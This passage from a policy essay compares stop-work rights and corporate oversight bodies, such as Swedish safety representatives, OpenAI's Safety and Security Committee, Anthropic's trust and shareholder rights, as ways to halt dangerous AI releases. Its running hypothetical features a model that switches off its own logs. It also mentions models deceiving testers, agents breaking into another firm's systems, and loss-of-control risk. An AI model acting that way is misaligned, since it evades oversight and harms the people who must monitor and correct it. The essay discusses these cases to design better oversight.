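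Section 6a lets a single representative demand that the employer fix a problem. If she doesn't know what would fix it, she can demand an investigation instead, according to *Safety representatives*, a guide from Arbetsmiljöverket, the national work environment authority. The employer must immediately confirm in writing that it has received her request and answer without delay. If it doesn't, or if it fails to consider the request within a reasonable time, she can refer the matter to Arbetsmiljöverket, which must then consider whether to order the employer to act or to prohibit the work. She can also go to the authority if she is unhappy with the employer's answer.

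Some version of this right has existed since a 1912 law on worker protection, according to Norstedts Juridik's *Det är krig säger chefen till skyddsombudet* ("It is war, says the boss to the safety representative"). The section sets no deadline in days, so the meaning of "a reasonable time" is open to dispute. But an employer that stalls risks losing control of the decision, which is a stronger threat than an American engineer can make under SB 53.

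Under Section 7, the representative can suspend work that involves immediate and serious danger to an employee's life or health if the employer won't fix the problem at once. She may do this verbally, but must then write down what she reported and why. Arbetsmiljöverket's *Suspension of work by safety representatives* describes what happens next. If the employer agrees about the danger, it fixes the problem, and work resumes when the representative agrees that it is safe. If the employer disagrees, it calls Arbetsmiljöverket, which normally inspects the workplace the same day or the next and sometimes decides by telephone. Arbetsmiljöverket then either prohibits the work or lets the employer resume it immediately. Either side has three weeks to appeal to an administrative court.

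Under the Swedish rule, the work stays suspended until the authority decides, so an employer that wants to resume must ask for a decision. In Hastings-Woodhouse's procedure, the people who want the pause to continue must get approval. The Swedish rule is better for an employee whose managers have already rejected her concern, but it works only because an outsider can settle the dispute within a day or so.

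The representative isn't liable for any loss the stop causes. Pappers, the paper workers' union, reprints this rule on its form for stops, *Blankett skyddsombudsstopp* (2024). Few people would stop an expensive machine or training run if they might have to pay for the lost time. The employer also may not give a representative worse pay or conditions because of her role. When she leaves the role, the employer must guarantee her terms equivalent to those she would have had had she never held it.

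Arbetsmiljöverket published these figures in its annual report for 2025:

| Year | Section 6a referrals | Section 7 stops referred to the authority | Inspections following stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 606 | 103 | 62 |
| 2022 | 485 | 103 | 47 |
| 2023 | 523 | 90 | 39 |
| 2024 | 424 | 76 | 31 |
| 2025 | 469 | 112 | 51 |

Covid accounted for 103 of the referrals and 30 of the stops in 2021. Sweden has about 96,000 safety representatives. That number comes from union figures, mostly from 2023, in Arbetsmiljöverket's report to the government on how to recruit more of them, *Återrapportering av regeringsuppdraget om att fler ska vilja engagera sig som skyddsombud* (2024). In 2025 the authority handled about one stop for every 860 representatives. The real number of stops is higher, because an employer that accepts a stop doesn't have to tell the authority, but even ten times as many would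 be about one a year for every 86 representatives.

These numbers are fairly good evidence that people who can stop work don't do it all the time, but much weaker evidence that representatives stop work whenever they should. In focus groups for the recruitment report, participants from blue-collar unions said that fear of falling out with managers and colleagues discouraged people from becoming representatives. Some workers in insecure jobs also worried that they could lose them by taking on a role with a reputation for making trouble.

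Arbetsmiljöverket doesn't say in its annual report how often it agreed with the representative. It often gets the two sides to find a solution themselves and makes no decision, and in other cases it decides from documents and phone calls. This is why it carried out far fewer inspections than the number of stops reported to it. Even a published success rate would leave out the cases the parties settled, including those where the employer saw at once that the representative was right.

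The law's biggest limitation for AI is that it protects workers, not the public. Its purpose, according to the translation *The Swedish Work Environment Act*, is to prevent occupational illness and accidents and ensure a good work environment. A safety representative at a Swedish AI company could use section 7 to stop work in a server room with faulty wiring, but not to stop the release of a model that might help a stranger make a biological weapon.

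The hazards are also easier to judge than those from AI. The most common reasons for stops in 2025 were the indoor environment and threats and violence, and about a third of the stops were in health and social care. An inspector can often assess such a problem in one visit. Deciding whether a model is deceiving its testers could take weeks, so an AI version of section 7 would need specialists on call and would have to allow halts of more than a day.

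### Line-stop cords and refusing to work

Hastings-Woodhouse also points to practices in other industries. At Toyota, anyone on a production line who suspects a threat to quality or safety can pull a cord, the Andon cable, to stop the line while staff deal with the problem. Many American construction and manufacturing firms have stop-work programmes that let employees raise safety concerns and refuse hazardous work without fear of retaliation.

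She describes broad authority to raise concerns as common and effective, but gives no figures on how often workers pull the cord or use the programmes. Her evidence comes from aviation, where simulations and real events show that poor communication, particularly from junior crew to their seniors, often causes accidents. That is a good reason to train junior staff to speak up, as airlines do, but it doesn't show how many of them would stop the work if they could.

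A car worker's decision is also easier than an engineer's, because he can usually see or feel the defect and a colleague can check it. The engineer may have only a suspicion and a few odd lines in a log.

The US stop-work programmes don't rest on a specific federal statute. In *Whirlpool Corporation v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court upheld a worker's right to refuse a task without punishment if he reasonably fears that it will kill or seriously injure him. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a similar right would let a contractor on an AGI project refuse his own duties but not halt the project. If the engineer in the example refuses to prepare the model for release, her manager can give the job to someone else and keep the launch date. She probably wouldn't qualify for the protection anyway, because the danger she fears is to other people.

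### Whether AI staff can stop work now

None of the OpenAI or Anthropic rules described so far gives an individual employee the right to halt training or a release. Raising a concern through either company's staff channel does not pause the work during the review.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the company's procedures after the training pause of August 2026. The compulsory reviews in it can hold a model back at two points in its development, but they don't let an engineer stop a run if she sees something alarming in the logs.

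Some frontier developers may have stop rules that they haven't published. Some engineers can probably also stop a training run without asking anyone, because looking after it is their job. But being able to stop a run doesn't give them the right to. An engineer who halts one because the hardware is failing can expect her manager's support. If she halts it because she thinks the model is dangerous and her manager disagrees, she needs a written rule that prevents him from simply restarting it and the company from punishing her for acting in good faith.

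## What directors and oversight bodies can demand

A board of directors can overrule the chief executive, so a director who shares the engineer's worry has more power than the engineer. But boards decide by majority, and a single director has only one vote. If most of her colleagues trust the chief executive, she has to rely on her rights to put the matter on an agenda, see the evidence and get advice from someone management did not choose.

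### What one or two directors can do

OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, where a company's bylaws decide who can call a special meeting of the board. Bylaws commonly give this power to the chair, the chief executive and a stated number of directors. A director who wants a meeting about a safety concern needs one ally if that number is two, but needs the chair to agree if it is a majority. She can't avoid the need for a meeting by circulating a written resolution, because a Delaware board can act without a meeting only if every director consents.

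At a board meeting, a director can propose that the board order a safety review and delay the release until the review is finished. She will probably lose the vote, but if the minutes are accurate, they will show what she proposed and who voted against it, and a court or regulator may read them later.

A director's right to information is stronger because she can use it alone. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets any director inspect the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to her position. If the company refuses, she can ask the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, for an order, and the company must then prove that her purpose is improper. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the court held that a company generally can't use legal privilege to hide its lawyers' advice from a sitting director. It can withhold that advice if she has already become the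 company's adversary, or if the board has openly formed a committee that excludes her and has its own lawyers.

So the director can probably get the engineer's test results. She can't use section 220 to make anyone run a new test, because it covers only existing records. A lawsuit would be too slow for a launch two weeks away, although the threat of one may be enough.

Committees can give a minority of directors power if the full board agrees in advance. If a board of seven authorizes a three-member safety committee to delay releases, any two of the committee's members can delay one. However, a majority of the board can usually take that authority back.

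A director who wants independent advice may have trouble paying for it. The company's lawyers act for the company and mostly take instructions from its managers, and a single director has no automatic right to hire other lawyers at the company's expense. US rules require that the audit committees of listed companies have the authority and money to hire their own advisers. A company could write the same requirement into its safety committee's rules and extend it to technical experts. An outside opinion may also change how the other directors vote. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on experts chosen with reasonable care, so directors are comfortable approving a launch after a reassuring report from the company's safety team, but less so if a second expert has disputed that report in writing and they haven't asked more questions.

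### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, the chair. The nonprofit controlled the company, and Microsoft and the other investors had no vote. No court ever overturned the decision, but Altman was back as chief executive within five days.

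The directors had the votes to remove Altman but couldn't keep the company running without him. Microsoft offered to employ Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the removal. Many employees also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. The directors never gave the public a specific example of what Altman had done. Three of the four who had voted against him left the board as part of the settlement.

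The evidence is mixed on whether Altman's removal was a failed safety veto. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. According to the summary, the old board had acted within its discretion, Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and the cause was a loss of trust, not a concern about product safety. In May 2024, Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, put more emphasis on safety oversight. She said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If she is right, the board was trying to oversee safety without reliable information, and its quarrel with Altman was partly about that.

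Toner and Tasha McCauley, another of the departed directors, concluded that a company's self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit. A less pessimistic reading is that the directors chose a drastic remedy and prepared for it badly. WilmerHale found that they had acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond. Both explanations are plausible, and under either one, a board that can only accept a chief executive's decision or dismiss him will usually accept it. A board that wants to use its power over safety therefore needs smaller measures, such as delaying a model by two weeks, which staff are much less likely to threaten to quit over.

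### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

OpenAI put such a measure in writing when it restructured in October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business and appoints its directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, whom campaigners had petitioned to intervene, agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists California's, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises a nearly identical set.

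Most of the safety commitments concern the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). OpenAI's board created it in May 2024 with Altman as a member. He left that September, when Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. Under the memorandum, the SSC must remain a committee of the nonprofit, and its chair may not sit on the PBC's board.

The SSC can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the model meets every threshold in the company's own framework. In the example, the engineer's model may score below every limit OpenAI has set for biological or cyber risk and still be switching off its logs. The committee could stop the release even if management correctly says that the framework permits it.

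OpenAI also promised a contract between the nonprofit and the PBC that would give the SSC an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. Normally, a release that needs approval waits until the committee says yes, while a release that the committee can only halt goes ahead until the committee stops it. The memorandum provides for both powers, and OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders can't tell whether a release would go ahead if the committee had not decided by launch day.

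The committee's power before release is also unclear. The SSC oversees safety in "model development and deployment", which should include training. But halting a release is the most drastic measure the memorandum mentions. If a model became dangerous during training or while only staff were using it, OpenAI's managers could argue that the committee can advise them but not order them to stop.

### The duty to consider only the mission

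When directors of OpenAI's public benefit corporation (PBC) decide a safety or security issue, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Directors of an ordinary PBC would have to balance its mission against shareholders' financial interests. An OpenAI director who wants a release delayed for safety reasons can therefore tell her colleagues that the cost to investors is legally irrelevant.

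They could still outvote her and give a different reason. A director might sincerely believe that people will benefit from having the model sooner, or that a less careful competitor will get ahead if OpenAI waits. Both arguments are about the mission, but they also suit the shareholders. Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies accountability in nonprofits, told Fortune (2026) that because neither the nonprofit's mission nor the company's explicitly mentions safety, "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it". The attorneys general tried to address this by tying the duty specifically to safety decisions. The Delaware Department of Justice also describes the mission as including the safe development and distribution of the technology. That description would help in an argument about what the mission means, although the mission's own wording would carry more weight.

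The scope of the duty depends on which decisions count as safety decisions. The campaign Not For Private Gain, whose authors include lawyers and a former OpenAI employee, regretted in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the duty doesn't explicitly extend to matters such as lobbying. OpenAI has not publicly explained how it determines which decisions are about safety.

### Whether the committee can start a review itself

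On paper, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can oversee and review the company's safety "processes and practices", which seems broad enough to let it open a review whenever it likes. But in September 2024, OpenAI said company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. If the committee relies on these briefings, it will mostly review what executives bring to it.

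The memorandum improves on this by giving the chair information rights. Kolter may attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees as an observer. He receives everything the PBC's directors regularly receive, and anything else they are given about AI safety and security. But if executives haven't told those directors about the missing logs, this clause doesn't oblige them to tell Kolter.

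He may get more help from a less noticed commitment, which requires the PBC to give the nonprofit free access to the staff, models and research that it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The SSC could apparently use this access to interview the engineer and have somebody repeat her test, without relying on the goodwill of the executive in charge of the launch. The SSC would first have to hear about her concern. If the company resisted, the nonprofit's board, most of whose members also sit on the PBC's board, would have to support the request.

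### The 21-day rule

The memorandum is harder to change than a safety framework. It can end only if both OpenAI and the Attorney General agree in writing, and disputes under it go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. OpenAI must tell the Attorney General in advance about any material change to the SSC's authority, though the memorandum doesn't specify how many days in advance.

The nonprofit must give the Attorney General at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four other changes: a change of control of the PBC, a change to the PBC's mission, a material reduction in the rights attached to the nonprofit's special shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice must include all the facts the Attorney General needs to evaluate the change. An incomplete notice doesn't count as filed, so it doesn't start the 21 days. A notice that arrives after 5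 p.m. counts from the next business day. The Attorney General can also hire experts to examine the proposal and charge the nonprofit for the reasonable cost.

None of this applies to a decision to release a model. The notice gives the Attorney General time to ask questions and, if necessary, go to court, but an objection within the 21 days does not by itself block a proposal.

The rule about incomplete notices would still be worth copying into a right to demand a safety review. Suppose a company must give its reviewers the test results 14 days before a launch, but hands over half of them on time and the rest the night before. Under an ordinary deadline, the company could claim that the 14 days have passed. Under a rule like California's, the 14 days would start only when the reviewers had everything, and the company would have to delay the launch. The drafter would need to list the required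 documents, however, or the two sides will argue about whether the file is complete.

### How often the committee has delayed a model

The best evidence that the SSC uses its powers is Kolter's testimony on 12 May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's restructuring. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the trial transcript in a review of OpenAI's compliance with its commitments. Kolter said the committee had formally requested a delay twice. Many other times, it had asked for information or more data before its final review, which also ended up delaying the model. He said there had been no pushback.

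This is sworn testimony about actual delays, which is more than the public has for any comparable body at another AI company. The delays caused by requests for data suggest that a release normally waits for the committee's review, as it should when the committee has an approval right. They also show that a committee can slow a launch without a confrontation by insisting on an answer before it decides.

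But Kolter didn't say which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what changed as a result, and nobody outside OpenAI knows. His description would fit both a two-day delay to finish paperwork and a two-month delay to fix a dangerous flaw. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee hasn't yet asked for anything expensive. He also said that the committee had "requested" delays, although it has the authority to require them. A request works as well as an order only if management grants it, and management could refuse the next one.

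TechCrunch reported in September 2026 that the SSC has the final say on whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra, then its most capable model. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of that report, adds that Kolter had not commented publicly on OpenAI's recent security incidents. OpenAI did not respond when TechCrunch asked for Kolter's view of the company's approach to safety after the incidents.

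### The critics' findings and OpenAI's replies

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. The SSC consists of part-time board members who oversee a company with thousands of employees. The nonprofit had hired people to run its grants but still had no chief executive in September 2026. At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

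Taylor's answer reasonably describes who does the research, but it is more worrying for oversight, because a committee without its own analysts has to ask the people it is checking to explain their work. It could hardly tell whether a safety report left out the engineer's result. A few full-time technical staff who reported to Kolter would make a large difference, and the PBC would have to pay for them if the nonprofit reasonably needed them.

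The two boards also overlap almost completely. OpenAI explains in *Our structure* that it did this "to avoid fragmented governance" and to make the mission and commercial success advance together. The overlap has some merit, since two separate boards could give management conflicting instructions, and directors who sit on both know what the business is doing. But a director who has approved a launch plan on the PBC's board is unlikely to condemn it on the nonprofit's board. California requires directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on their separate duties, but a training course probably can't do much about this.

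Money could also influence the nonprofit's decisions. Not For Private Gain pointed out in 2025 that the nonprofit holds a warrant entitling it to more shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which could bias even the SSC towards speed. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez, who runs the bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY, had joined both boards. According to Not For Private Gain, both companies are OpenAI customers important enough for OpenAI to profile them on its website.

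The PBC's other shareholders can remove its directors, but only with a two-thirds vote, and they can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The nonprofit held 26% of the shares when the restructuring closed. If it opposed a removal and every share carried one vote, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. The shareholders have no such power over the nonprofit's board, so they can't remove Kolter from the SSC for delaying a product.

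Not For Private Gain went further and judged OpenAI's directors "potentially noncompliant" with their duty to consider only the mission, mainly because of the July 2026 security breach at Hugging Face. This is its weakest finding, because directors can consider only the mission and still fail to prevent an accident, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what its directors considered.

### The second independent director

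The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to have two nonprofit directors, Kolter and one other, who do not sit on the PBC's board. Ten months later Not For Private Gain complained that Kolter was still the only one. Soon afterwards, in September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano as the second. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He also joined the SSC, and attends the PBC's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. He advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

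Christiano's appointment meets Delaware's condition that at least two directors stay off the PBC's board. California calls for at least one "current" director of the nonprofit to serve only on the nonprofit's board, and OpenAI had written that a second Foundation director would "transition" to that position. Both phrases suggest that an existing director would leave the PBC's board, whereas Christiano is new. The Attorney General may well not object. A newcomer who understands the technology is probably more useful to the SSC than a director who has resigned from the other board, but the overlap among the remaining directors is as large as before.

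In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but warned that these numbers only express his subjective beliefs. He also wrote that other people should judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they can verify from outside.

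In September 2024, the committee's four members were Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. If Christiano's arrival is the only change since then, two of the five members are independent of the PBC's board. They could ask questions that the others might not, but if the committee decides by simple majority, they would need a third vote to halt a release.

### The Preparedness Framework and the delayed model

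When Not For Private Gain reviewed OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* in September 2026, the framework still described the company as it was before the restructuring. It didn't distinguish the public benefit corporation from the nonprofit or mention that the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release that meets the thresholds, so an employee who read only the framework would not have known about the power most useful to her.

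On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. OpenAI had intended to update the framework before any model reached that level, because the existing version specified no safeguards for one that did. But the rewrite, which Constantin (2026) described in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, was still unfinished, so OpenAI had to choose Astra's safeguards without a standard agreed in advance. This makes an oversight committee's job much harder, because its members have to decide what would be adequate while the company is waiting to launch.

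Not For Private Gain also compared the framework with OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*. Only the older document makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for determining whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. SB 53's fines apply to the newer document, so the internal check that an employee would most want to enforce has less legal force.

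OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor model. In its November 2026 account of how it manages risk, OpenAI doesn't say what the SSC did. The committee may have ordered the delay, supported management's decision or only heard about it, so this doesn't count as a third formal delay by the committee.

The PBC's annual report on its mission would be a natural place to explain this. California requires a public report at least once a year, so the first was due around the end of October 2026. OpenAI had not published it by September. Not For Private Gain asked the company to disclose when the SSC had delayed models, how it learned of security incidents and what staff it had. OpenAI could disclose all of this without revealing how its models work. But the memorandum only requires the report to show progress towards the mission, so the company could comply without mentioning the SSC.

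### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave its outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, more power over who sits on the board and less over individual models. The Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. Anthropic said in 2023 that the number would grow in stages until the Trust elected a majority, within four years. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Christiano was one of the original five trustees but left in 2024 to work for the US government.

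Electing directors is a slow way to deal with a dangerous model. The directors owe their duties to Anthropic, which is also a PBC, and must balance its public purpose against the shareholders' interests. The trustees can't tell them how to vote. If the director in the example sat on Anthropic's board, the trustees could replace a colleague who disagreed with her, but probably not within two weeks. The trustees' influence comes mainly before a dispute, because a chief executive who knows that the Trust chooses most of the board has a reason to take its concerns seriously.

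The trustees' general information rights are narrow. Their shares entitle them to notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. This would cover a merger, for example, but not obviously an alarming test result.

The Responsible Scaling Policy fills part of this gap by letting the trustees require an external review of a Risk Report. They don't need management's agreement or, as far as the policy shows, a particular reason. But the review examines a report that Anthropic wrote. If the engineer discovers the problem a week after a report comes out, the trustees may have to request a review of a document that doesn't mention it, or wait months for the next report.

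Anthropic's shareholders can change the Trust, or take away its powers, without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agrees. In 2023 Anthropic defended this by saying that the Trust was an experiment and might have serious flaws. It said the required supermajority would rise as the Trust gained power, but its description did not give the percentages needed to judge how secure the Trust is. An override that needs 90% of the votes is a precaution against a disastrous mistake, but one that a founder and two large investors could use together would make the trustees wary of upsetting shareholders. OpenAI's investors have no equivalent power over the SSC, and OpenAI can't change its commitments to California without the Attorney General's consent.

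### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

None of these three has a separate body like the SSC or the Trust with published powers over model releases. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose board also oversees businesses such as search advertising and self-driving cars. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Delaware law gives a worried Alphabet director the same right to inspect records as any other director, but Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of the votes and can replace her.

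Mark Zuckerberg likewise controls a majority of Meta's votes. But Meta has an independent Oversight Board, which chooses its own cases from users' appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta must obey its rulings on individual posts and respond publicly within 60 days to its wider recommendations. The board has no authority over which AI models Meta releases, but it shows that a company with a controlling founder can agree to let outsiders start a review and to answer them by a deadline, at least when the review concerns a post rather than a product.

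xAI was founded as a public benefit corporation but gave up that status in 2024. Elon Musk merged it into SpaceX, which he also controls, in February 2026. Its risk framework assigned responsibility for particular hazards to "risk owners" inside the company. Such a person may be conscientious, but he still works for Musk.

These companies are closer to the norm than OpenAI or Anthropic. Stelling and colleagues found that twelve companies' frameworks had a median score of 20% for risk governance. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 75%. This gap was wider than in any other part of the frameworks, even though good governance doesn't depend on unsolved research, as some technical safeguards do.

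| Who | Can they start a safety review? | What they learn without asking | Can they stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minority of directors at a Delaware company | They can propose one, if they can get a meeting | Board papers | No |
| OpenAI's SSC | Apparently yes | Briefings on major releases; the chair sees what the PBC's board sees | Yes |
| Anthropic's Trust | Yes, an external review of a Risk Report | Risk Reports, after management has decided; notice of major corporate changes | No |
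| Anthropic's board | Yes, by majority vote | Risk Reports, after management has decided | Yes, by majority vote |
| The boards of Alphabet and Meta | Yes, by majority vote | No published rule for individual models | Yes, but the controlling shareholders can replace them |

The SSC has the strongest power of any separate oversight body in the table, but an engineer at OpenAI can't be sure that Compliance will pass her concern on to it. OpenAI could fix this by sending Kolter and Christiano a copy of every safety concern that Compliance closes over the reporter's objection. They would need help reading the copies, which is another reason to give the committee its own staff.

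## What shareholders, courts and charity regulators can compel

Anyone who owns one share in a Delaware company can ask to see some of the papers its directors received about a safety problem. Other shareholder rights require larger holdings, from $2,000 of shares for a proposal at an annual meeting to $2 million or more for a lawsuit over a company's public purpose. These rights are unlikely to stop a launch two weeks away, but shareholders can use them to reveal what a board knew and make it expensive to ignore a hazard.

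### One share: seeing the board's papers

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law gives shareholders a narrower right to inspect company records than directors have. The shareholder writes to the company, explains her purpose and describes the records she wants. If the company refuses or hasn't replied within five business days, she can ask the Court of Chancery for an order. A shareholder who wants to investigate wrongdoing must show a "credible basis" for suspecting it, which is much less than proof. A general fear of AI would not meet that standard, but reports that the company's agents had broken into another firm's systems might.

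Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. Courts had sometimes ordered companies to hand over executives' emails, but a shareholder can now normally get only formal records, such as board and committee minutes and the materials directors received in connection with their decisions. To see anything else, she must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific record is essential to her purpose. If the company failed to keep minutes, the court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent.

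In the example, a shareholder could find out whether the board discussed the model that switched off its logs. She would see the engineer's test results only if management had given them to the directors, and she probably wouldn't see the messages in which executives dismissed those results. At Anthropic, the most useful records would be those of the board's safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists the committee's members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

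Like a director, a shareholder can get only existing records, not a new test or a review. Section 220 also applies only to Delaware corporations, which excludes Microsoft, a Washington corporation, and SpaceX, the Texas corporation that owns xAI.

### One share: suing directors who ignored a critical risk

Board minutes that never mention a hazard can help a shareholder sue the directors for failing to oversee it. In 2015 a listeria outbreak linked to Blue Bell ice cream killed three people. A shareholder obtained the company's records under section 220 and found no sign that the board had regularly discussed food safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let his lawsuit go ahead. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring the risks most central to the business, and must not knowingly ignore the warnings it produces. At a frontier developer,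 a model evading human oversight would probably count as one of those central risks.

A shareholder needs only one share to sue, but must have owned it when the failure happened and must keep it during the case. She sues on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company. She must first ask the board to bring the claim itself, or show that at least half the directors couldn't consider the request impartially. The usual time limit is three years.

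These suits come after the harm, but a settlement can change how a company handles later concerns. In November 2021, three years after the first of two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in all, Boeing's directors settled one such suit for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to add a director with safety expertise and create an ombudsperson programme for employees to raise concerns.

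Most such claims fail, because the shareholder has to show bad faith. Directors who discussed the engineer's result and wrongly decided that the model was safe enough would almost certainly win. Courts are also reluctant to punish directors for taking lawful business risks, and many AI hazards involve no violation of law. California's SB 53 may help shareholders because it allows a company to be fined for breaking its own safety framework, so a board that knowingly ignores a breach is ignoring a violation of law.

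Executives have a duty of oversight too. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that corporate officers must report serious warning signs in their area to their superiors or the board. An executive who deliberately kept the engineer's result from the directors could therefore be personally liable.

### $2,000 to $25,000: putting a proposal to a vote

Under Rule 14a-8 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a shareholder of a listed company can have a proposal of up to 500 words printed in the company's proxy statement, the document that tells shareholders what they will vote on. The shareholder must have held at least $2,000 of voting shares for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one year. Shareholders can't pool their holdings to reach these amounts.

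The proposal must normally arrive at least 120 days before the anniversary of the previous year's proxy statement. If the company sent out last year's statement in mid-April, the proposal is due by mid-December, for a vote in May or June.

Most shareholder proposals compel a company only to hold a vote. They ask the board for something, typically a report, and the board may decline even if a majority votes in favour. A proposal to change the bylaws can be binding, but in *CA, Inc. v. AFSCME* (2008), Delaware's Supreme Court held that such a bylaw must leave directors free to carry out their duties. The court suggested that bylaws should set the procedure for board decisions rather than dictate the decisions themselves. Shareholders could therefore probably require the board to discuss, within 14 days, any safety concern raised by two directors, but not to cancel a model.

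A company can leave a shareholder proposal out of its proxy statement if the proposal concerns the company's ordinary business, unless it raises a significant policy issue. Since February 2025 the SEC's staff have said that the issue must be significant to that company. A frontier developer would struggle to argue that catastrophic AI risk is not significant to it, but it could still object that a proposal dictating which tests its engineers must run is micromanagement. A request for a report on how the board handles unresolved safety concerns would be less open to that objection.

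### The SEC's withdrawal

For decades, a company that wanted to leave out a shareholder proposal asked the SEC's staff whether they would object. In November 2025 the staff stopped answering most of these requests on their merits, though they would still send a letter of no objection if the company said it had a reasonable basis for leaving the proposal out. They stopped sending those letters too on 14 August 2026 (Grannis, Mainoo and Ho, 2026, *SEC Further Modifies Its Rule 14a-8 Response Process*). A shareholder whose proposal is wrongly left out must now either persuade the company to include it or sue.

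SEC chairman Paul Atkins said that the first season under the new arrangement "did not create the chaos that many feared", according to EIN Presswire's *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*. Companies excluded proposals at about the usual rate, and shareholders filed only six lawsuits. But *Shareholder proposals and corporate governance in a season of regulatory uncertainty* found that shareholders had submitted about 20% fewer proposals, and that companies disproportionately excluded new and revised ones. A demand for an AI safety review would usually be new. Shareholders may also have filed few lawsuits because few people think a non-binding vote is worth the legal fees.

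On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8. The SEC argues in its fact sheet, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), that the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority and has held back the development of state law. Atkins had also complained that one person was behind about 41% of the shareholder proposals voted on in 2025–26, and that only 8% of that person's proposals won a majority. The SEC's proposal was open for comment for 60 days after its official publication, and Rule 14a-8 remains in force unless the SEC adopts the proposal.

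Without the rule, state law and each company's own documents would decide who may put a proposal in the proxy statement. Delaware has no equivalent requirement. Texas already lets some listed companies require a proposer to hold $1 million of shares, or 3% of the voting shares, and to solicit holders of at least 67% of the votes. Shareholders could still raise proposals in person at a meeting, but most investors vote beforehand by proxy. The SEC also wants to give management more freedom in casting those proxy votes, though individual shareholders could opt out.

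### Why a popular proposal can lose badly

Many technology companies give insiders extra votes. Suppose insiders own 10 of a company's 100 shares, with ten votes each, and outsiders own the other 90, with one vote each. The insiders have 100 of the 190 votes, or 52.6%. If holders of 60% of the outside shares support a safety proposal and every insider opposes it, the proposal gets 54 votes, or 28.4%. Even if every outsider supported it, it would get only 47.4%.

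A low vote can also keep a proposal off later ballots. Under Rule 14a-8, a company may exclude a proposal on a subject that shareholders have voted on within the past three years if support in the latest vote fell below a minimum. That minimum is 5% after one vote in the past five years, 15% after two and 25% after three or more. At the imaginary company, a proposal backed by 52% of the outside shares gets only 24.6% of the vote, so management could exclude it after the third vote.

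Shareholders have voted on several AI proposals at the largest technology companies:

| Company and meeting | Request | Votes in favour, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | Report on misinformation from generative AI | 21% |
| Meta, May 2024 | Report on misinformation from generative AI | 17% |
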